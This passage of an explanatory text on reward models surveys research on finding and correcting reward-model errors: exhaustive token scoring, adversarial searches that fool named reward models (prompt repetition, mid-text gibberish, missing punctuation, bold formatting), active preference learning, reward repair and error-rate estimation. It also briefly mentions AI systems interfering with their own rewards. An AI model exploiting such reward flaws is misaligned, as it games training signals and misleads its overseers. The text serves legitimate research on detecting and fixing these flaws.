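Best-of-n finds only responses that the policy is reasonably likely to write. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by scoring every possible one-token response. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each token in each reward model's vocabulary as the answer, including words, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

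They did this for ten public reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. The models built on Google's Gemma had vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 had 128,000, so one prompt produced about 1.8 million scores across the ten models. The check covered every possible one-token response to that prompt.

#### What the rankings contained

The top-ranked responses looked mostly sensible, but they differed between reward models from the same developer. A model built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", while one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom". The Gemma model's top-ranked responses also included "sonder", an obscure word that a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

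The lowest-scoring responses were more worrying. The Gemma model gave very low scores to words for violence, to slurs, and also to "blacks". The Llama model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code, but also to "homosexuals", which scored −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear mostly in the rejected responses of the training data, so the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores. They could not confirm this because the training data is poorly documented.

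Best-of-n probably wouldn't reveal an error like this, because it discards low-scoring responses. The error could still affect training by making a policy avoid a subject.

The researchers also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. A few answers scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. This preference for common words could push policies towards generic writing. After adjusting for positivity, the researchers found that the preference was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", but only five for "greatest" and two for "best".

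#### Comparison with people's rankings

An odd ranking is not necessarily an error, so Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with people's. They used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. It had 1.8 million comparisons covering more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

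The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model agreed with people on about 65% of pairs and with another reward model on about 78%. A model with a plausible overall ranking can still give its highest score to a strange response. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

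One of the largest differences was for "Black people", which the site's visitors ranked around 200th and the models ranked around 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they were asked "which do you rank higher" rather than which is greatest. These factors could easily explain a gap of a few hundred places, but they are less likely to explain one of more than 6,000.

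Some of the variation between reward models comes from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tracked how reward models ranked words during training. Those based on Llama initially favoured words about individual agency, while those based on Gemma favoured words about connection with others. Training on more preference data reduced the difference. The study covered only these two model families and two kinds of value.

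#### The limits of one-token responses

Reward models learn mostly from full-length responses, so a single token is an unusual input even when the prompt asks for one word. The search covered every single-token response, but only for a few prompts. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how the patterns they found would affect a policy in training.

Scoring every response of one length can also miss much higher scores among responses one token longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token responses, which is too many to score. The researchers therefore used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that starts with some text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score.

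For the small Gemma model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56. Sequences of two or three tokens that added asterisks, which mark bold type, to "LOVE" or "LIFE" scored above 9, so formatting alone could roughly double the top score. For longer answers about the best thing ever, one of the highest-scoring results included the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, the highest-scoring answers named nothing and emphasised that the question was subjective or debatable. Unlike the exhaustive search, this algorithm may miss the highest score.

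### Looking for responses that only one reward model rates highly

A high score alone does not show that a response is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to narrow the search. They train a language model to write responses y to a prompt x that make

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

as large as possible. R₁ is the reward model under test and R₂ is the second one. The response must also score higher on R₁ than the starting policy's average response to that prompt.

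The researchers put both reward models on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 3 on R₁ and 1 on R₂ gets a search score of −7, while one that scores 1 on R₁ and −3 on R₂ gets 31. The large λ matters because the researchers wanted responses with very low R₂ scores, and the two models' scores can also differ on responses that both rate as good.

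The first test of the method used a gold reward model and two proxies that differed only in the order of their training data. For each of the 128 test prompts, the method found a response that the first proxy rated above average and the gold model rated about two standard deviations below average. A policy trained on the ordinary reward for three times the optimal number of steps produced such responses only 1.3% of the time.

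They then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to one response in a pair and the judge preferred the other. People judged 50 pairs for each method.

| Reward model under test | Over-trained policy, judged by people | Adversarial search, judged by people | Adversarial search, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adversarial search, judged by Llama 405B |
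|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork could give a high score to a response that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a list of bad responses that one reward model scored highly would be a poor test for the next.

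The success rate also depends on the judge. For Llama-Nemotron, it was 83% when people judged the responses and 24% when Llama 405B did. Bukharin and colleagues note that the same responses may fool AI judges too, so an AI judge could miss the errors the search is meant to find.

#### Training on the errors

The researchers added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response and marked as the rejected one. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best results were only slightly better. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

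After the change, the reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. This is another case where benchmark accuracy predicted what happens in training poorly.

The search cannot distinguish a bad response that both reward models rate highly from a good one, and two models trained on the same kind of data may well share errors. The search could also mistake good responses for bad ones. The researchers assumed, without asking people, that each adversarial training example was worse than the ordinary response, so if R₂ was wrong, the new data could teach the reward model to reject something good. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the trained policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the examples.

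Disagreement between reward models was informative only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so a slight disagreement between two models is little reason to suspect either.

### Testing a suspected bias with edited pairs

A strange high-scoring response does not show which of its features raised the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests possible explanations by editing responses. A language model compares two responses and suggests a feature the reward model may be rewarding, such as answering directly before giving background. A second language model adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

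In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" Adding a direct denial to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct answer from the start of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

He and colleagues used the results of such tests to train the model that suggests explanations. Even then, only 38% to 48% of its suggestions passed both edits, depending on the models involved. GPT-4o's suggestions passed 35% to 38% of the time, and about 25% would pass if the edits moved scores at random. A convincing explanation of a reward model's choice is therefore more likely to fail this test than pass it.

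Passing shows that a feature affects the score, but not that it should not. In the cattle example, the direct answer really is better. To look for biases, the researchers applied the method to 50 pairs and used a language model to help filter out features that improve a response. Six remained:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished or technical language
- restating details from the prompt
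- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- sounding more certain or urgent
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

Some of these help only in certain situations. An estimate of uncertainty, for example, is misleading unless it has a basis, so people would still have to judge the edited responses.

The researchers then created training pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Training on these pairs raised all three reward models' accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of superficially attractive bad responses. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting these features added only 2.5 points. For the other two models, it added 3.1 and 0.4 points. He and colleagues did not train policies on the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether the policies would behave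 better.

### Whether the errors would ever appear in use

A reasonable objection is that many of these responses would never occur. No ordinary chatbot answers a question with a string of code fragments, and a reward model's absurd scores can be harmless if nobody writes the text being scored. Fixing these errors also costs money and may make the reward model worse at judging normal responses.

Training is itself a search for high scores. Random behaviour hardly ever reached the error in the Mirage reward, but a policy trained on that reward found it. Whether training finds a response depends on how likely the policy is to write it at the start and how much extra reward it earns.

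The model of training that predicted the *CriticHack* results gives a rough threshold. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If ordinary responses all score about the same, a faulty one with an original probability of p makes up half of the final policy's output when its extra reward is

β × ln(1/p).

With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response needs an extra reward of about 1.4. A string of 20 tokens, each with a one-in-100,000 chance, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and needs an extra reward of about 23. So a short, fairly natural fault is much more dangerous than a long string of nonsense with the same score.

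This threshold describes the best possible policy under the penalty, but real training may never reach that policy. Training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces, and a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ will not appear by chance. Such a response can still emerge gradually if each small step towards it raises the score. For example, a policy might first leave out a few commas and eventually stop using punctuation.

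The experiments by Bukharin and colleagues partly support both sides. Their over-trained policies often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so ordinary training did not find most of the errors that the adversarial search found. But teaching the reward model to reject the adversarial responses let ordinary training continue for longer without the policy getting worse, which suggests that at least some of the errors found by the search were related to ones that training exploits.

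Developers can check whether a particular error matters by having people confirm that the response is bad, then counting how often the fault appears among best-of-n winners as n grows. In the numerical example, the fault's share of winners rises from 0.1% when n is 1 to 10% when n is 100 and 63% when n is 1,000. A fault that never appears even at large n is less urgent, though reinforcement learning may still produce it.

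The best evidence that a reward model's error matters would come from training policies on the original model, a corrected one, and one given the same amount of ordinary extra data. The error matters if the fault becomes more common only in policies trained without the correction, and people rate those policies lower. Bukharin and colleagues come closest to this test, but they used AI judges and reward models to rate the trained policies.

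## Asking people about behaviours chosen to expose errors

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so engineers have to decide which behaviours to ask about. In active learning, an algorithm selects the question whose answer is expected to change the reward model most. Best-of-n and adversarial search are used to look for behaviour that scores too high, whereas active learning is also used to look for behaviour whose score is uncertain. Questions chosen this way give a misleading estimate of how often the reward model is wrong, unless engineers correct for the selection.

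### Two ways to choose a question

One method is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same judgments but start from different random settings. Each model predicts which of two behaviours a person will prefer. The algorithm then selects the pair on which the predictions vary most for a person to judge.

The other method starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. The expected information gain of a question is

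H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the right reward function, because people are inconsistent.

In this example, the car earns 1 point per unit of progress, and the collision penalty is equally likely to be 5 or 50. Question A compares a parked car with a 10-unit drive that has one collision. Question B compares two collision-free drives of 30 units. We assume that people choose the better option 90% of the time, or choose at random if the options are equally good.

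| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the first option if the penalty is 5 | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of choosing the first option if the penalty is 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left if the penalty were known | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Variance of the two predictions | 0.16 | 0 |

Both methods choose question A. An algorithm that looked only for unpredictable answers would have no reason to prefer it.

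### When every model shares the error

Now suppose that the true penalty is 50 but the two candidates are 5 and 8. Both rank the 10-unit drive above the parked car, so the algorithm calculates that question A would provide no information, even though a person would rank the two the other way. It selects a question about a 7-unit drive instead, because the two candidates rank that drive differently. The person chooses the parked car, and the algorithm assigns more probability to a penalty of 8, which is less than a sixth of the true value.

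Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give general formulas for the error and disagreement of an ensemble. Suppose each of J models has an error that is the sum of a part shared by all the models, with variance S, and its own independent part, with variance I. The error of their average score then has variance S + I/J, while their expected disagreement is (1 − 1/J) × I, which does not include the shared part.

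If an ensemble of five models has S = 1 and I = 0.1, its average has an error variance of 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. If a second ensemble of five has S = 0 and I = 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble disagrees ten times as much, but its average has about a fifth of the error variance.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the part of the error shared by all the models cannot be identified from their scores alone. If every model gives long responses two points too many, the scores are the same as if long responses really were two points better. Finding the error takes outside evidence or further assumptions, so some questions should go to people even when all the models agree.

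Shared errors also occur in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of language reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but some faults survived because every member made similar mistakes. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), adding members with a common bias does not solve this, because a policy trained on the growing ensemble converges to the policy that the biased average favours.

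### Clips from an agent that is still learning

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents simulated robot tasks and Atari games using human comparisons. While an agent practised, contractors compared pairs of clips of its behaviour. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the contractors those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. Each robot task took 700 human comparisons, and each game took 5,500.

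The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated labels. Some tasks went better when they chose pairs at random instead of by disagreement. They call selection by disagreement a crude approximation and say it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information.

Collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training worked poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the change in the agent's behaviour during training. Early in training, a Pong agent misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so the clips people compared probably showed many lost points and few scored ones.

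The clips in a pair generally started from different states, which can make a correct reward function look wrong. The instructions reduced this problem by telling contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Contractors could also answer "can't tell", and the system discarded those comparisons. Discarding them keeps bad labels out but leaves the reward model untested on comparisons that people find confusing.

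#### Chosen pairs against random pairs

Later work on language models has also found random selection hard to beat. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tried ensemble-based selection on real human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement over random selection. In a synthetic test where the right answer was known, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its real uncertainty, which probably explains the failure.

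*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that several established selection methods produced worse training data than random sampling. Pairs with a large expected difference in quality worked better, apparently because their labels were less noisy. However, a pair that is easy to judge helps find errors only if the reward model might get it wrong.

Some evidence also favours active selection. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a reward model trained on actively chosen pairs picked better responses from sets of eight than reward models trained on pairs chosen by competing methods. Two other reward models scored the responses, so the result could reflect errors the models share.

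### Inventing behaviour to ask about

Clips of an agent show only situations it has reached. If a reward model fails to penalise driving off a cliff, a car has to drive off one before a person can label the clip. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST that avoids this. It uses recorded behaviour to train a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and then searches that model for trajectories worth asking people about.

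The search looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J measures how well a trajectory serves the aim of the search, and p is the trajectory's probability under the world model. A larger λ keeps the trajectory more realistic. ReQueST runs a separate search for each of four aims. The last column describes what the searches produced in a car-racing game.

| Aim | Purpose | Result in the racing game |
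|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model over-rates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Settle uncertain cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Novelty | Cover behaviour unlike the labelled examples | The car stays still |

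A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models learn from the labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. In these experiments, a program with access to the true reward took the user's place.

#### What the invented trajectories exposed

In a navigation task, the agent learned in one corner of a square and was tested in the opposite corner, with a trap nearby. The first demonstrations ran up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model assigned even higher reward to going further in that direction. The search for high reward therefore led to the far corner, well past the goal. The simulated user labelled that corner neutral, which corrected the reward model before any agent acted on the error.

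The final reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this method with asking people about real rollouts, either from a policy trained on the current reward model or from a random policy. These rollouts rarely came near the trap, so the reward models didn't learn about it, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time.

The researchers designed the task to have this gap. They did the same in a task on handwritten digits, where the other methods could be used to ask people only about the digits 5 to 9 but the final test used 0 to 4. ReQueST's image generator was trained on all ten. When training and test conditions were the same in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

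Comparing ReQueST with random samples from the same world model is a fairer test of the four aims. ReQueST needed fewer labels in the navigation and digit tasks and produced a clearly better driver in the racing game.

No single aim was important in every task. Removing the disagreement search hurt performance on digits and navigation, while removing the low-reward search hurt most in the racing game, where unsafe states were otherwise rare. The novelty search helped with digits at first but later wasted labels on similar-looking images. Removing the high-reward search did no harm in navigation, even though that search had found the error in the far corner. This may be because the novelty search also went to the corners.

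### Can people judge invented behaviour?

A simulated user can label any state, however strange, but a person has to understand what the video shows. In the racing game, the search at first produced incomprehensible trajectories even with a large λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each trajectory from a real recorded state and add further restrictions. Results were best when the search chose only the car's actions and the world model predicted the consequences.

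Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Labelling took another 10 hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the situation was at each moment.

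The first 500 clips came from random actions. The researchers then searched for 100 clips with very high predicted reward and 100 with very low predicted reward. The final ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, compared with one for random actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent collected all three apples but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena.

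This is good evidence that people can give useful labels for invented video, at least when the danger is as visible as a cliff edge. It is less informative about high-reward errors, because the human labels covered only distance from apples and hazards, while a hand-written bonus rewarded the agent for eating an apple.

People can also judge a video correctly and still give a misleading label. If the world model wrongly shows a robot's gripper holding a cup that would really slip, a person will approve a plan that breaks the cup. Rahtz and colleagues mention a related difficulty. A porcelain cup held over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are few nearly unsafe situations to learn from. They also warn that future AI systems might interfere with their own rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

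### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

The methods so far learn most or all of the reward from human labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which instead starts with a partly correct, hand-written reward function and searches for its errors.

It needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

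1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record k trajectories from this policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Ask which is better in every pair that has one trajectory from each policy, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Use all the answers so far to learn a correction g, and add it to the original reward.

The trained policy's trajectories are likely to contain over-rated behaviour, and the reference policy provides something different to compare them with.

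#### How the correction works

Suppose the reward function gives 55 points to the trained policy's trajectory and 10 to the reference trajectory, but people prefer the reference. Taking more than 45 points from the first would fix the order, and so would adding more than 45 to the second. The comparison does not show which correction is right. PBRR favours taking points away, because reward functions that cause problems usually rate some behaviour too highly.

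It does this by choosing the g that minimises the sum of three terms:

- the usual Bradley–Terry error on all the comparisons
- λ × the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original reward ordered correctly
- λ × the average of g(preferred trajectory)² over pairs that it ordered wrongly

The second term discourages changes where the original reward agreed with people. The third discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so most of the correction comes from lowering the reward of the rejected one. λ is 10 divided by the number of correctly ordered pairs, so both penalties shrink as that number grows.

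#### Four faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks, including versions of the traffic and insulin tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Standing at a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
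| Motorway traffic | High average speed counts even if cars block the entry ramp | Imitates a few drives by a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Insulin treatment | Low cost matters more than the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of an automatic controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic restrictions | The political cost of lockdowns is missing | Imitates real governments' decisions | 6,241 |

The alternatives included training on the original reward while staying close to the reference policy, and learning a new reward from comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement. A further alternative, Residual Reward Modeling, also learned a correction, but from comparisons between the trained policy's trajectories.

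After two rounds, PBRR's policies performed much better than all the alternatives on three tasks. On the traffic task, they performed as well as policies trained on a newly learned reward. No alternative finished ahead of PBRR on any task within the number of comparisons tested. With nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on each task except traffic. This is a lenient standard, but no alternative was significantly better than PBRR at any point after the comparisons began.

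#### Why the choice of pairs mattered

In the tomato task, comparing two trajectories from the same policy did not reveal that the sprinkler was worthless, just as comparing collision-free drives does not reveal a faulty collision penalty. Under Residual Reward Modeling, the trained agent headed for the sprinkler every time. Its trajectories differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way, so people's answers raised the reward for those tomatoes. The reference policy watered tomatoes elsewhere, so comparing it with the sprinkler agent exposed the error.

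Learning a new reward failed differently, with the agent returning again and again to the same tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned that being at a tomato was good. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes had always been better in the comparisons, but the reward model could not distinguish visiting many tomatoes from visiting one repeatedly.

The way PBRR learned the correction also mattered. When PBRR minimised only the ordinary Bradley–Terry error, it raised the reward for the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered. The new agent copied the reference policy and ignored the other tomatoes.

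PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, and the researchers conclude that it matters more for the reference to cover different behaviour than to be good. The original reward function still had to contain some useful information. When PBRR started from a random reward function, it failed to find a good policy for the tomato task.

#### When the comparisons stop finding errors

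PBRR can stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example, which works like this one with four possible behaviours:

| Behaviour | Original reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D (reference) | 3 | 4 |

The first policy chooses A. People prefer D, so PBRR lowers the reward for A to below 3. The next policy chooses B, which people do prefer to D. The reward now matches people's preferences in every comparison, so PBRR makes no more changes, and nobody asks about C, the best option.

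The paper's guarantee is consistent with this result. If the labels contain no errors and the comparisons cover everything the two policies do, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference. This guarantee is very weak when the reference policy is random. A stronger theoretical result applies to a version of PBRR that also explores other policies, but the experiments did not use that version.

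Longer training can also uncover new errors. New policies trained on the repaired rewards did well in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, but the insulin policy's results got worse when the researchers trained it for much longer than they had during the repair.

#### Simulated answers

In these experiments, a program answered in place of people. It based its answers on the true reward and made random errors, more often when two trajectories had similar values. The researchers say that so many expert judgments would have been too expensive. In the tomato task, performance fell when they doubled the noise level, at which a comparison previously answered correctly 90% of the time would be answered correctly only 75% of the time. Raising the noise level by 10% made no difference.

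One round of the pandemic task has 6,241 comparisons, which would take real people about seven hours at four seconds each, the rate for Christiano and colleagues' two-second clips. A whole simulated pandemic would take far longer to judge than a short clip. However, the comparisons involve only 158 trajectories, so rating each trajectory once might take much less time.

Real people might also miss the faults, because someone watching fast traffic on the motorway might not look at the drivers waiting on the entry ramp. The simulated answers always took those drivers into account.

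### Asking about whole reward functions

Another approach is to ask people which of several reward functions is best. Practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty study did poorly at this when they saw only the reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets people answer by looking at the behaviour each candidate would produce.

In one example, Alice is designing a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 direct flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The mistake doesn't affect the results on her test data, so she doesn't notice it until the program later buys a cheap overnight ticket.

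The algorithm instead offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best ticket available, so Alice would never have compared them while looking for the best one. If the flights are otherwise alike, her choice of the $8 flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

The algorithm chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. To interpret the answer, it assumes that Alice chooses a candidate with a probability proportional to

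exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. This requires working out a policy for each candidate, which the researchers did in advance for a pool of 100.

The method was tested on ticket buying and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid, using simulated answers to 20 questions. The reward functions it inferred led to better decisions in new environments than those inferred from randomly chosen questions or from asking the designer to pick the single best reward function for the training environment. Even randomly chosen small questions overtook this last approach after as few as five answers, because they revealed preferences among suboptimal behaviours.

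This method has the same blind spot as ensembles when none of the candidate reward functions is right. In one experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the algorithm considered only reward functions that added up each feature's separate contribution. It ended up with little uncertainty about its answer but still made poor decisions in new environments.

The questions also depend on what the training environment contains. If none of the available flights leaves at night, no choice between them can show how much Alice dislikes flying overnight.

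## Estimating how often a reward is wrong from a deliberately skewed sample

When engineers pick behaviours to expose errors, errors are far more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The engineers can still work out the ordinary error rate if they know how strongly they favoured each kind of behaviour.

Suppose ordinary behaviour makes up 99% of what a policy does, and the reward function disagrees with people on 0.1% of it. Rare behaviour makes up the other 1%, with disagreement on 20%. The true overall rate is

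0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%.

People then label 1,000 cases, 500 drawn at random from each group. On average they find 0.5 disagreements among the ordinary cases and 100 among the rare ones. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives about 10%, more than 30 times the true rate. The correction is to calculate each group's rate separately and weight it by the group's share of use:

0.99 × (0.5/500) + 0.01 × (100/500) = 0.299%.

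Statisticians call the groups strata and the result a stratified estimate. Poorly chosen groups don't bias the estimate, because it relies only on random sampling within each group and on correct weights. For example, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts an AI model's answers by the model's reported confidence, and the estimate is unbiased even if that confidence is badly wrong. Without random sampling, labels establish very little. If someone hand-picks 1,000 cases out of 100,000 and finds no disagreement, the labels alone can't rule out any overall disagreement rate from 0 to 99%.

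### How to divide the labels

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Here it is for three ways of dividing 1,000 labels, in percentage points:

| Ordinary cases | Rare cases | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, rare group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.16 | 12.6 |
| 887 | 113 | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.14 | 1.8 |

The top row samples each group in proportion to its share of ordinary use. Splitting the sample evenly instead has little effect on the estimate of the overall rate but makes the estimate of the rare group's rate seven times as precise.

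The middle row gives the most precise overall rate. It follows Neyman allocation, which assigns labels to each group in proportion to the group's share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. Nobody knows those standard deviations beforehand, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses an approximation.

Even 0.11 points is more than a third of the rate being estimated, because disagreements in ordinary behaviour are so rare. With 500 ordinary labels, people will more often than not find no disagreements. When that happens, the overall estimate is about 0.2%, but by the rule of three, the ordinary rate could still be up to 0.6%.

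The rare group's rate matters more if training makes rare behaviour common. If its share rises from 1% to 30% while the rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate becomes 6.07%. Engineers can estimate this by reweighting their old labels with the new shares, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points for the even split and 3.8 points for the 990–10 split.

An automated judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to groups where a language model predicts human ratings well. This removes the most reviews when the model's accuracy varies greatly between groups and the well-predicted group is large.

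### Weighting individual cases

The same correction works without groups. If p(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the sample, the importance weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The estimated rate is the sum of the disagreements' weights divided by the number of labels. With the even split, an ordinary case has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a rare one 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. On average, the estimate is (0.5 × 1.98 + 100 × 0.02)/1,000, which is 0.299% again.

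Weighting can correct for a behaviour only if the sample could have contained it. If engineers ask people only about cases on which several reward models disagree, the estimate will miss the errors those models share. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, states this condition and mixes ordinary samples into the skewed ones. If a tenth of the sample comes from ordinary use, every case can appear and no weight can exceed 10. Adversarial searches are also hard to correct for, because usually nobody can calculate how likely the search was to find a given response.

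Large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose an error makes up one in 1,000 cases in use but only one in 100,000 in the sample, so its weight is 100. About 99% of samples of 1,000 will miss it, making the estimate 0.1 percentage points too low. The other 1% will contain it, and that single label will add 10 percentage points. The estimate is correct when averaged over many samples, but a single sample will almost never give a figure close to the error's true rate.

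The weights also change once the policy is trained, because p then describes different behaviour, and for language models the change can be enormous. If a new policy gives every token of a 200-token response a 5% higher probability than the old one did, the weight of that response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. For a pair of such responses it is about 300 million. When Ackermann and colleagues used such weights to retrain a reward model, they raised them to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02, and accepted that this brings back some bias. The shrunken weights were still useful for training, but an error rate calculated with them would mostly describe the old policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on reward error with a factor that, much like K in the regret bound, grows as the policy moves into regions rare in the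 reward model's training data.

### Agents that fail once in 110,000 attempts

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used importance weights to estimate how often trained agents failed at two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to follow a randomly generated track without hitting a wall. In the other, a humanoid body had to stay standing from a random starting pose. Estimating how often a reward function is wrong poses the same sampling problem.

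After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would find no falls about 7% of the time, and would usually find too few to learn which starting poses are dangerous. The researchers therefore trained a failure predictor on records of the same agent from earlier in training, when it fell much more often. They already had these records, so training the predictor required no new episodes.

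To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they followed these steps:

1. Draw a starting condition x at random and accept it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure.
2. Run the agent from each accepted start, and count any failure as 1/√f(x).
3. Average these counts over all runs, then multiply by the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions.

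For example, if a start has a predicted failure risk of 1%, the procedure accepts it 10% of the time and counts a failure there as 10 failures. Using the square root of the predicted risk as the acceptance probability gives the smallest variance when the same start leads to failure only some of the time.

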